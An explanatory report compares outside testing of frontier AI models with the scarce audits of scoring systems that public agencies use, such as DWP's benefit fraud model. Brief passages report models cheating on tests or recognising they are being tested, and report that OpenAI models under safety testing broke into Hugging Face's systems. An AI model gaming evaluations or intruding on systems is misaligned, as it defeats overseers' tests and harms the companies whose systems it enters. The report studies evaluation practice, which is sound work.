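# The evaluation gap between frontier AI models and the AI systems used in public services

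## Two kinds of AI system and what it means to test each

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A few developers build them, and they can do many tasks, from writing software to answering medical questions. Decision-support systems are software that scores, ranks, flags or matches people to help an official, a clinician or a lender decide, for example, who gets a benefit, a hospital appointment or a loan. Outsiders test frontier models much more than they test decision-support systems.

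Gemini 4 Argon, a frontier model from Google, went through several kinds of testing in autumn 2026. When Google introduced it on 30 September, only a set of trusted cybersecurity partners could use it, and the company was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access before release, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model*. In October, Britain's AI minister said that the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, was also evaluating Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which is 217 pages long according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, has sections on independent external testing.

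Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a much less famous model to estimate how likely it is that a request for an advance on Universal Credit, a state benefit, is fraudulent. DWP has used it since May 2022, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*, by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, puts the model's workload at almost a million requests a year. DWP first published a detailed analysis of the model's fairness, which it did itself, in July 2025, after three years of live use. It withholds the model's architecture, training data and scale of use from its public record of the system, *Universal Credit Advances Model*.

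DWP's model does get tested, but it doesn't need the same tests as Argon. A frontier model has no single job, so its testers ask what it could do, for instance whether it could help someone break into a computer network. They have to ask this before the public gets the model, mostly using tasks they have made up. Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) warns that a model that fails to show an ability in a test may still have it under other circumstances. Evaluators have no rigorous way to put an upper limit on what a model can do.

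A benefit model performs one task for a known population. Testers can check how often it makes mistakes and about whom, and the department already holds much of the evidence in its case files. In that respect, it should be easier to test than a frontier model. The obstacles have more to do with access, record-keeping, and whether anyone has a duty to check.

### From a record to a decision

Most decision-support systems work in the same way. The software takes records about a person, such as a claim form, a payment history or a hospital file, and computes a score, often an estimate of how probable some outcome is. The deployer (the agency, hospital or lender that uses the system, as distinct from any vendor that built it) sets a threshold, and the system flags any case that scores above it. A caseworker then reviews the flagged case and makes a decision, and somebody later records how the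 case turned out.

In DWP's system, the records are live claim data and the score is a probability of fraud. High-scoring requests go to an employee, who approves or declines the advance without seeing the score or learning that a model made the referral. Claimants typically receive an advance the same day if no fraud control flags it, and a day later if the model refers it and the employee approves it.

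The recorded outcome is the easiest step to overlook. DWP's fairness assessment of July 2025, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, counts a referral as correct if the employee refused payment. The department is therefore measuring its model against another person's judgement, made on the evidence available that day. It also trains the model on past outcomes, so old judgements shape new scores. Outcomes exist only for requests that somebody checked. DWP partly addresses this by also sending employees a random sample of low-scoring requests, which gives it some chance of finding fraud that the model missed.

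The software in the middle of this chain can be very simple. Universal Credit claimants send about two million messages a month through their online journals, and DWP uses a program to pick out those that suggest a risk of harm. According to PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025), the program searches for certain words and phrases, multiplies them by weights and marks the message as urgent if the result passes a threshold. The serious mistake here is failing to flag a message that suggests harm, because the person who wrote it may be in danger.

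Some consequential systems use no machine learning. Counsel's *Good decision making AI ADM in welfare benefits* describes data-matching systems, which look for discrepancies between DWP's records on a claimant and those of other government agencies. Other systems apply fixed rules. In October 2026 DWP issued its first notice requiring banks to check accounts that receive certain benefits against a list of eligibility rules. Most of the list is secret, but Flanagan's *Can the DWP really check your bank account?* gives two examples: savings above £16,000 while claiming Universal Credit, and more than four weeks apparently spent abroad while receiving pension credit.

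A rule like that has no training data to inspect, and anyone with access to it can compare it with the law. Someone still has to count how often it flags the wrong person. It could, for example, flag a claimant whose account exceeds £16,000 only because it includes money held for a relative. DWP says in *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* that a flag does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing. Leaving out such systems because they are not "really" AI would also leave out some of the worst failures, such as Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran on arithmetic and pursued many benefit recipients for debts they did not owe.

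Credit scoring is the same kind of system, although most lenders are private companies. A lender takes an applicant's records, computes a score, sets a cut-off and later learns whether the borrower repaid. It never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid, much as a benefit agency never learns about the claims it did not check. Outside bodies have also supervised credit scoring for longer than any other scoring of this kind. The United States passed a law against discrimination in lending in 1974, well before most public agencies had any model to supervise.

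### Reading the numbers

Almost every test of a scoring system uses the same few measures, which can be defined with one invented example. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 claims, 50 of which contain an overpayment. A model scores every claim, and the agency then checks all 1,000 by hand, which no real agency could afford to do.

| Score | Claims with an overpayment | Correct claims | All claims |
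|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Middle | 15 | 285 | 300 |
| Low | 5 | 595 | 600 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all cases in which the predicted thing is true (50 of 1,000, or 5%). If the agency flags only the high scores, it flags 100 claims. The detection rate, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the system flags (30 of 50, or 60%). Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true (30 of 100, or 30%). The other 70 people face a check even though their claims were correct.

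Lowering the threshold to include the middle scores would catch 45 of the 50 overpayments, a detection rate of 90%, but it would flag 400 claims in total, so precision would fall to about 11%. The model is the same at both thresholds. Choosing between them means deciding how many correct claims are worth checking to find one more overpayment, which is a policy decision.

AUC does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with a tie counting as half. The table contains 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs of one overpayment and one correct claim. The 30 high-scoring overpayments score above the 880 correct claims with middle or low scores in 26,400 pairs, and the 15 middle-scoring overpayments score above the 595 correct claims with low scores in another 8,925. In 9,350 pairs the two claims fall in the same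 band, and these count as 4,675. The total is 40,000 out of 47,500, an AUC of 0.84. Random ranking would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

An AUC of 0.84 is of little use for judging what happens to the people the system flags. If the same model were used on a caseload in which only 10 claims in 1,000 contain an overpayment, and it ranked claims just as well as before, the high threshold would flag 6 overpayments and about 73 correct claims. Precision would drop from 30% to about 8%, but the AUC would still be 0.84. Plain accuracy is an even worse guide. In the original table the model is right about 91% of claims, while a program that never flagged anybody would be right about 95%.

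Published figures often supply only some of this. DWP reports that its model is around three times more effective at identifying fraud risk than a random control sample. This ratio is roughly precision divided by prevalence, which is six in the invented table. A ratio of three would fit a system in which 3% of flagged requests and 1% of all requests are fraudulent, or one in which those shares are 60% and 20%. The department's most senior official wrote to Parliament that DWP has no formal random programme to measure the exact share of advance requests that are fraudulent (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*).

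DWP also reviews existing Universal Credit claims. Only 21% of these reviews find a payment error, according to Administrative Fairness Lab research reported in IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. The current selection method therefore has a precision of 21%. DWP is testing a machine-learning model to help select cases, and anyone assessing the trial can compare its precision with that figure.

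### Who tests, and how much of the system

An audit is a structured examination of one system, with documented findings, by someone other than the team that built it. Evaluation is a broader term that also includes a developer's or deployer's tests of its own system, called first-party evaluation, such as DWP's fairness assessment. In second-party evaluation, the developer or deployer chooses and pays an outside tester, as when a hospital hires a consultancy to test its triage software. In third-party evaluation, the tester is independent of both the developer and the deployer.

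Independence does not guarantee access. In August 2026 the IMA, a public body that protects the rights of EU citizens living in Britain, closed an inquiry into whether DWP's advances model disadvantages some nationalities. The IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) explains that it was satisfied because DWP had shown it data on a site visit, discussed the department's own fairness assessment and pointed it to other bodies' reports. Much of the material was classified, and the IMA published no measurements. Its conclusion may well be right, but readers have to trust both the IMA and DWP, which is a weaker position than the words "independent body" suggest. Frontier testing has a similar problem, since the AI Security Institute sees unreleased models only under voluntary agreements with their developers.

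Funding terms can also limit what an audit covers. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an independent audit of how Barcelona's public employment agency shortlists job seekers, based on about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs. The funding terms restricted the audit to bias and fairness, so it did not measure privacy or governance. The vendor of the matching software did not disclose its ranking logic to the agency or the auditor.

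Tests also differ in how much of the world around the software they cover. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) sets out the three levels usually used to describe this. Capability evaluation tests the AI system by itself, human interaction evaluation examines what happens when people use it, and systemic impact evaluation examines its effects on institutions, the economy or the environment. The paper uses misinformation as an example. A capability test can establish that a model produces false statements, but whether readers believe them depends on the setting, and whether public trust in the media suffers depends on many other factors as well. The paper's survey of existing safety tests for generative AI found that most covered only capability.

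Weidinger and her co-authors, all at Google DeepMind, wrote about systems that generate text, images and sound, and said the framework "may also be applicable" to other AI. It applies fairly easily to a benefit model. Detection rate, precision and AUC describe the score, so they belong to the capability level. DWP hides the score from its employees to guard against human bias. Whether this works belongs to the human interaction level, because a deployer can't tell from data on the score. The systemic impact level covers whether people with valid claims give up applying because they expect an investigation. A deployer could work on the levels in any order, or on all of them at once.

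### Three meanings of "evaluation gap"

Writers on AI use the phrase "evaluation gap" for different problems. In November 2024 Apollo Research, which tests frontier models, used it for a shortage of good tests at a time when safety policies and laws were coming to depend on evaluations that did not yet exist or could only spot-check a risk. Building one good set of tests could take a small team several months, and even widely used sets had faults. In SWE-bench, for example, a significant number of the 2,294 programming problems were underspecified or impossible to solve.

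*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (OECD.AI, 2026) uses "evaluation gap" to mean that test results fail to predict how AI performs in real use. Test scores may be inflated, or the test environment may differ from the one in which people use the system. The article recommends testing throughout a system's life and suggests borrowing from assurance practices in financial services. The problem affects public agencies as well as frontier developers, because a fraud model that did well on last year's claims may do badly once claimants or fraudsters change their behaviour.

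The third gap, and the one that matters for public services, is the unequal attention given to frontier models and deployed public systems. Galdón-Clavell writes that researchers have written a great deal about AI in employment and welfare services but have carried out comparatively few independent evaluations of systems in use. Unequal attention may be partly justified, because a frontier model reaches far more people than one agency's fraud score does, and some of its possible failures are far worse. But a benefit model's error rate is no less important to the people it flags. More money for frontier tests would help with the shortage that Apollo Research described, but if public agencies got none of it, the difference in attention would grow.

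## How frontier models are tested, and why testing gathered there

Most outside testing of a frontier model before its release depends on the developer's permission. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to show the US government their unreleased models, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. That gave one small government office voluntary agreements with all five developers that Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counts as major. Britain's AI Security Institute also has access agreements with the major developers.

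### What happens before a release

The developer starts by giving testers access to the model, often in a form the public will never use. The American office, then called CAISI, said when it announced the May agreements that developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. A tester who has only the public version can't tell whether the model refuses because it lacks the knowledge or because a safeguard stops it from answering. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part.

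Next the testers decide what to look for. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the institute approached this before February 2025, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. It picked models likely to match or beat the best existing ones and examined four things:

- whether a model could help someone cause harm, above all with chemical or biological weapons or cyberattacks
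- how it might affect individuals and society, for instance by manipulating people's beliefs or giving them unsafe advice
- whether it could carry out long sequences of actions by itself in ways that limit human oversight
- how well its safeguards hold up

For each danger, staff try to map how something the model can do could lead to actual harm, and then design tests along that path. If the worry is an inexperienced attacker, the test prompts have to resemble what such a person would type. The institute found that performance varies greatly across cyber domains, so a model that does poorly on one kind of cyber task may still give useful help with another.

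The institute described three tiers of testing, which it called its ideal and a work in progress. The lightest tier is automated. The model answers sets of questions, and a second AI model grades the open-ended answers against a marking guide written by experts. In other tasks, the model uses a set of tools to try to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system, which makes success easy to score. These tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If the results are worrying or surprising, staff spend another week or two on the standard tier, where they work by hand to draw out the model's best performance and specialists probe it.

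The most intensive tier can take several weeks. It includes full red teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model or defeat its safeguards, and sometimes an uplift study. In an uplift study, researchers give some people the model and others only existing tools, such as internet search, and measure how much the model helps. Such studies come closest to answering what governments want to know, but they cost too much to run for every danger.

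The company Scale AI built DualChem, one of the newer automated tests, in partnership with the US office. The government chose the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The test has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm, and Scale keeps them private so that models can't learn the answers in training. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly. The best scored roughly 67%. Models answered most of the questions they identified as potentially dangerous. Scores on DualChem don't measure how many more people could now make something harmful, so a test like this can't replace an uplift study.

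Developers publish many of the results in a system card, which describes a model's tests and their outcomes. The card can also include outside testers' findings. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found but none that its American counterpart found.

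After that, it is mainly up to the developer whether to fix the problem, delay the release or go ahead. The British institute has no direct regulatory powers, and in its *Early lessons* it judged the science too young for an independent test to certify a model as safe. In the United States, nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to the testing office, as Transformer reported in July 2026. Governments can act by other means, and some jurisdictions now place legal duties on frontier developers. The US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable in 2026, and the administration delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it. The testing office is part of the Commerce Department but was only peripherally involved in these decisions.

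In September 2026 the heads of several developers also signed a White House accord that asks companies to maintain internal monitoring teams, commission independent assessments and set up independent board committees to receive the audit reports (Indian Defense News, *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and by early November the administration had not said how it would check compliance.

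### The institutes, their mandates and their money

The AI Security Institute, part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, says its purpose is "equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI." It has £66 million a year and employs more than 100 technical staff. The institute has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the department's annual report, DSIT (2026). The government allotted the institute £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million in October.

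The American office began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its official mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to be industry's main government contact for testing commercial systems. It evaluates capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." It is also meant to assess adversaries' systems and guard against foreign regulation that the US government considers burdensome. By May 2026 the office had completed more than 40 evaluations.

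It did this on $10 million a year, unchanged for three fiscal years. A bill in Congress would provide $20 million a year, and its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the office will need closer to $100 million (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). Estimates of how this budget compares with Britain's vary. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, while Transformer wrote that Britain's institute had almost six times the funding. The one-eighth figure fits better with Britain's £66 million, which would equal six times $10 million only if a pound were worth about 91 cents.

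Eleven jurisdictions, including the EU, India and Singapore, now have an institute or similar body that tests general-purpose models, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*. Korea and Singapore recently ran a joint test of whether AI agents leak data. Outside government, the best-known specialists are METR, an American non-profit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour, among other things. Both work with developers, and they too depend on developers for access to unreleased models.

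### What developers report about social impact

Besides posing national security risks, a general-purpose model may repeat stereotypes, work badly in some languages or leak personal data. These faults matter a good deal if a public agency uses the model to deal with claimants. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) examined how thoroughly developers and outsiders report on such problems. They collected 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 sources published after release, most of them entirely by third parties. They left out evaluation reports by the AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo because those deal with other dangers, such as biological weapons.

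The team scored each report on seven topics. A report got 0 if it had no evaluation of a topic, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation properly. First-party evaluations averaged 0.77 and third-party ones 2.64. The scores measure how much a report discloses, so a badly designed test could still get a 3 if the report described it fully.

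| Topic | Developers' release reports with no evaluation | Third-party entries in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Privacy and data protection | 83% | 162 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 92% | 0 |

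The two averages exaggerate how much more careful outsiders are. A developer's report gets a zero for every topic it leaves out, whereas a third-party study of bias is mostly scored only on bias and gets no zero for ignoring carbon emissions. The paper's tables allow a rough correction. Release reports averaged about 0.56 over all topics but included information in only about a third of the possible places, so where developers reported anything, they averaged about 1.7. That is still well below the third-party average of 2.64, but developers' main failing is that they leave topics out altogether.

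Outsiders can't fill all of these gaps. Anyone who can use a model can test it for stereotypes, but only the developer knows how much electricity the training used or what it paid the people who labelled the data, which is why the last row has a zero.

Reporting on environmental impact has declined. Its average score was 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022, though for only four models, and stayed below 0.3 in the first three quarters of 2025. The score for bias fell from 1.5 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the following quarter, the last in the data. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models. One said that bias was not a priority in the current political climate and that their organisation played it down. The same person said that evaluations often happen only if they help sell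 the product, affect the business or are required by regulation.

Developers report unevenly even on the models that attract the most scrutiny. The study also looked at models apart from any particular use, so an agency couldn't learn from a high score how a model would treat the agency's claimants.

### The case for putting frontier models first

The case for concentrating testing on frontier models rests first on how bad the worst outcome could be. An agency can switch off a faulty fraud model, reopen the cases and repay people, even if it can't undo all the harm. Nobody can recall a pathogen once it is spreading, or the weights of a model once people around the world have downloaded them. A small chance of irreversible harm may outweigh many ordinary errors, and testing before release is most valuable where mistakes may be impossible to correct later. The AI Security Institute set its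 priorities this way, concentrating on the risks with the greatest potential for harm and on subjects such as national security, where governments know things that other testers don't.

Frontier testing is also efficient. A handful of developers make the models, so a little over 100 technical staff in one institute can examine most of the important ones. A flaw in a widely used model affects every company, hospital and ministry that builds on it, and fixing the model helps them all. Testing benefit models is less efficient because each agency has its own records, rules and population, so an agency can learn fairly little from an audit of another agency's model. Benefit agencies in rich democracies also already answer to courts, national auditors, regulators and the press, whereas frontier developers had no specialised public overseer until 2023.

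This is a strong argument for having the institutes but a weaker one for doing little else. It shows that frontier testing deserves a lot of money, but not that the next million pounds would do more good there than in a field that has hardly any. The two kinds of system don't differ cleanly in scale, either. DWP's advances model handles almost a million requests a year, and a fault in it also affects everyone it scores. The probability of an AI-assisted catastrophe is very hard to estimate, whereas an agency can count how many people its model wrongly flagged last year.

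In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) object that the institutes' mandates cover frontier models and dangers such as biological and cyber risk or loss of control, but give nobody the job of examining systems already in use or measuring how those systems affect the people they score. Their paper is mainly about Africa, Latin America and Asia, but they make the same criticism of institutes in richer countries. In richer countries, other kinds of scrutiny partly make up for this gap, but most of the countries they studied, they write, have no such scrutiny.

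They go too far in writing that the mandates include no monitoring after deployment. The British institute tests models before and after launch, and the American agreements provide for assessment after release. The average budget they give for the institutes, $10 million, matches the American office's but is far below the British institute's. Their organisation, Eticas, carries out audits, and Galdon Clavell is president of an association of algorithmic auditors, so they also have a stake in the matter.

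Their main point still holds, and it can be checked against the mandates. Retesting a chatbot after launch is a different job from finding out how many claimants a fraud model wrongly flags. The AI Security Institute lists seven research areas, from cyber misuse to the resilience of society, and none of them covers software that scores claimants, patients or borrowers. An institute can hardly be blamed for sticking to its mandate, but setting one up does not mean a government has arranged for anyone to check its benefit system.

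### Do the two kinds of testing compete?

Indirect evidence suggests that frontier testing and audits of public systems compete for staff only a little. If frontier testing did draw staff and money away from those audits, governments would face a hard choice. Frontier institutes need people who understand weapons chemistry, computer intrusion and the training of large models. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, told Congress that such experts are hard to recruit because they can easily earn more in the private sector. The institutes therefore usually compete with AI companies for staff. An audit of a benefit model needs statisticians, people who know the benefit rules and, above all, access to case records. Some statisticians and machine-learning engineers could do either job.

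Frontier testers also spend heavily on computing power, and sometimes on things no benefit auditor would buy. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, the head of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, describes a request to build a harder cybersecurity test from unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Twenty at the higher price would cost a fifth of the American office's yearly budget. Galdon Clavell and Magaard, by contrast, completed thirteen assessments of AI systems in Africa and Asia using a method that development teams with few resources could manage. The assessments were less thorough than full audits but still revealed risks worth acting on in every system.

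Competition for public money is a more plausible explanation. The AI Security Institute and the Government Digital Service, which builds online services for the rest of government, are in the same department, so the same ministers could pay for either kind of testing. Besides the £120 million for the institute, HM Treasury's list for the October 2026 package included £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for cyber defence and £70 million for a centre to find vulnerabilities in infrastructure. No item was specifically for auditing the scoring systems that departments already use. The nearest was a £60 million procurement scheme that covers AI assurance along with health care and security.

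A smaller institute would not necessarily have meant more audits. Galdon Clavell and Magaard think auditors appear once somebody with leverage requires audits and pays for them, and that hardly anybody does. The developer who spoke to Reuel's team described much the same thing inside a company, where evaluations often wait for a commercial reason or a legal requirement. If they are right, cutting frontier testing would free some money but give agencies no more reason to commission an audit than they have now.

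### Frontier testing falls short too

Public services lack the attention that frontier models get, but frontier testing has serious problems too and is not a finished method they could simply adopt. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they now get days with a model before release, down from weeks. Under the AI Security Institute's timetable, a few days is enough to run the automated tier but not to check and report the results, let alone bring in experts. Testers often share a single connection to the model with a usage cap, which they reach before they have run all the tests they want.

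The institute warned in July that tests may understate a model's cyber risk if testers spend too little on computing power, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Models increasingly cheat on tests or recognise that they are being tested, so evaluators cannot be sure how the models would behave elsewhere. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed several of the practical difficulties to the voluntary arrangement, because an evaluator who needs a company's permission has to stay on good terms with it.

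A government tester also has to stay on good terms with its own government. CAISSI has no permanent leader, and officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Critics fear this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring the office more influence and money. In June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models, Transformer reported. NIST's draft guidance for uplift studies remains open for comment until February 2027, but it covers testing methods rather than results.

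The timing of the tests is also disputed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad aims could do damage during training or internal testing, before any pre-release check is complete. In July 2026, while OpenAI was still testing its models for safety, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

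## How many public systems are in use, and how many have been audited

No government or researcher has a complete list of the AI systems that public agencies use, and the number of audits is even less certain. Outside testers know that a frontier model exists because its launch makes the news, but a public agency can start scoring people without announcing it. DWP had used its Universal Credit advances model for more than three years before it published an official record of it in December 2025.

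### How outsiders find out that a system exists

Some governments keep official registers. In Britain, public bodies describe their tools on a standard form, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), and the government publishes the records online. The government introduced the form in 2021 and made it mandatory for all departments on 6 February 2024, by policy rather than by law. US federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, which began with an executive order in 2020 and became a legal requirement in 2022. Amsterdam and Helsinki have registers of municipal algorithms.

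Public bodies also disclose systems in documents written for other purposes. DWP disclosed in its annual accounts that it was using an algorithm to flag potentially fraudulent benefit payments and stop them before they went out, according to the Public Law Project's *Poor transparency in automated systems erodes public trust, Commons committee warns*. DWP planned to extend the pilot but had not published an analysis of its effects on equality.

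Where governments keep no register, researchers sometimes compile one. The best-known figure for Latin America, 234 public-sector algorithms, comes from a 2024 Harvard paper by Sebastián Smart. Researchers at GobLab, a laboratory at Chile's Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, maintain a public repository of the Chilean state's algorithms.

Campaigners and journalists seek internal documents through freedom-of-information requests or leaks. Big Brother Watch obtained DWP's fairness analyses of the advances model and several pilot tools, and reports that the department went to court to try to keep details of the model's data risks secret. The threat of a lawsuit can also produce information. The Public Law Project sent DWP a formal letter on behalf of the Work Rights Centre, another charity, setting out eight possible grounds for a legal challenge, and continued the correspondence partly to learn how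 the department uses automation.

Sometimes a court orders an inspection. Two civil-society organisations, ODIA and CELS, challenged a facial recognition system that the city of Buenos Aires was allowed to use only to look for fugitives. Court-ordered technical examinations showed that officials had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and in 2022 a judge declared the system unconstitutional.

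Apart from the registers, these routes mostly lead to systems that somebody already suspects. An ordinary scoring tool in a regional hospital may never attract a lawsuit or a campaign, so it may never appear on any list.

### What the counts include

Smart's 234 algorithms are mostly in social protection, health, education, justice and public security, and about 60% date from the past four years. The researchers could rarely establish which institution runs an algorithm, whether it is still in use or how well it works. Galdon Clavell and Magaard treat 234 as a lower bound. That holds for systems that have existed, but the figure could overstate the number in use if many never went live or have since shut down. Galdon Clavell and Magaard know of no similar inventory for Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia.

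The British register grew from 33 records in March 2025 to 125 a year later, when the Public Accounts Committee, Parliament's spending watchdog, published *Government use of data analytics on error and fraud* (2026). Only 11 records mentioned fraud in February 2026, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs* (2026). Computer Weekly's *UK government lacks ambition to fight tax fraud, says PAC* (2026) adds that just two of those were filed in 2026, both by the data protection regulator.

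Much of this growth comes from departments publishing overdue records. They released all but nine of the 125 records after the start of 2025, although the form had existed since 2021 (Trendall, *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, 2026). Emran Mian, the senior official at the department responsible for the register, told MPs in January 2026 that he was fairly confident it contained most, but not all, of the records it should (Public Accounts Committee, *Government use of data analytics*, 2026). A record that mentions fraud does not necessarily describe software that scores people. For example, the Public Sector Fraud Authority, which leads the government's work against fraud, has published a record for a tool that helps officials write fraud risk assessments.

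Australia's information commissioner counted agencies instead of systems. In October 2025, her staff reviewed the websites of 23 agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions, for OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that four agencies disclosed using automated decision-making: the tax office, Services Australia, and the departments of veterans' affairs and health. Nine mentioned it without confirming whether they use it, and ten did not mention it at all. None had published a policy on its use.

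The other 19 agencies are not necessarily hiding anything, because an agency may have the authority to automate decisions and never use it. But the reviewers found outside evidence of automation at two of them. One, a regulator, said in its AI statement that it doesn't use AI without human oversight, although its online portal calculates fees automatically. Both may be true, because a fee calculator need not be AI. A register that covers only AI can miss automated decisions like these, and the commissioner recommended that agencies disclose everything from simple calculators to machine learning.

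### The American inventory and its blanks

The US inventory for 2025 is by far the largest of these lists, with 3,611 entries from 41 agencies, up from 2,133 the year before. Some of the increase comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, mainly because it began to include research and development, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The inventory leaves out the Department of Defense, parts of the intelligence community and any use that agencies can't make public, according to FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way*. It also includes plans, pilots and retired systems, and agencies list only 1,040 of the 3,611 entries as deployed.

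The White House budget office, OMB, requires agencies to take minimum precautions with "high-impact" AI, including testing before deployment. Agencies gave 445 entries that label. An AI use qualifies only if it is the "principal basis" for a decision or action. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that, among entries that could be matched across two years, agencies had removed 32 from the higher-risk category, including software that helps FBI field offices sort threats. In more than half of these cases, agencies said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. DWP could make the same argument about its advances model, because an employee who never sees the score decides whether to pay.

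AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* tallies what agencies reported about precautions for the 445 high-impact entries:

| Precaution | In place | In progress | Not applicable | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | – | 318 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | – | 318 |
| A way to appeal | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

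Agencies may have tested more than 10% of their high-impact AI, because a blank means only that an agency didn't answer. Some of the 445 also aren't in use yet. But Brookings looked only at deployed high-impact uses and found that more than 85% lacked some of the required information, so early-stage projects don't explain all the blanks.

Veterans Affairs, which has 215 of the 445 entries, may explain many of the blanks. In April 2026 it uploaded a new version of its inventory that filled in the missing sections for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. If OMB compiled its file from the earlier version, the department could account for up to two-thirds of the blanks on testing.

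The department made that change around 3 April, the deadline for agencies to adopt the precautions or stop using the AI. The Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot uses as not high-impact, which exempted them. Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services posted no update. NASA said that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review.

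Even a completed entry is an agency's description of its own work. One answer agencies give under "independent review" is "CAIO Review", a review by the agency's own chief AI officer, which may be useful but is a first-party evaluation.

### Why there is no audit rate

Galdon Clavell and Magaard looked for published audits and assessments of systems in use in Latin America, the Caribbean, Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia, and found fewer than twenty from the past ten years. This count can't be divided by the 234 systems to estimate the share audited, because those systems are all in Latin America, while the search for audits also covered four other regions. They found no fully published audit in Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. Three of the audits, all from India, tested commercial face or speech recognition services rather than systems that a public agency was using.

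Even within Latin America, the share of systems that have been audited depends on the definition of an audit. The paper lists three published audits there that meet its strict definition. One covered Robot Laura, software that warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient may be deteriorating. Another covered a system for predicting teenage pregnancy in Salta, Argentina, and the third was the court-ordered examination in Buenos Aires. Three out of 234 systems is 1.3%. Including two audits that were finished but never released raises the share to 2.1%. Researchers at GobLab have also assessed more than a dozen Chilean systems for bias and transparency, and the Colombian organisation Fundación Karisma analysed a welfare classification algorithm from documents alone. Including those raises the share to at least 8%.

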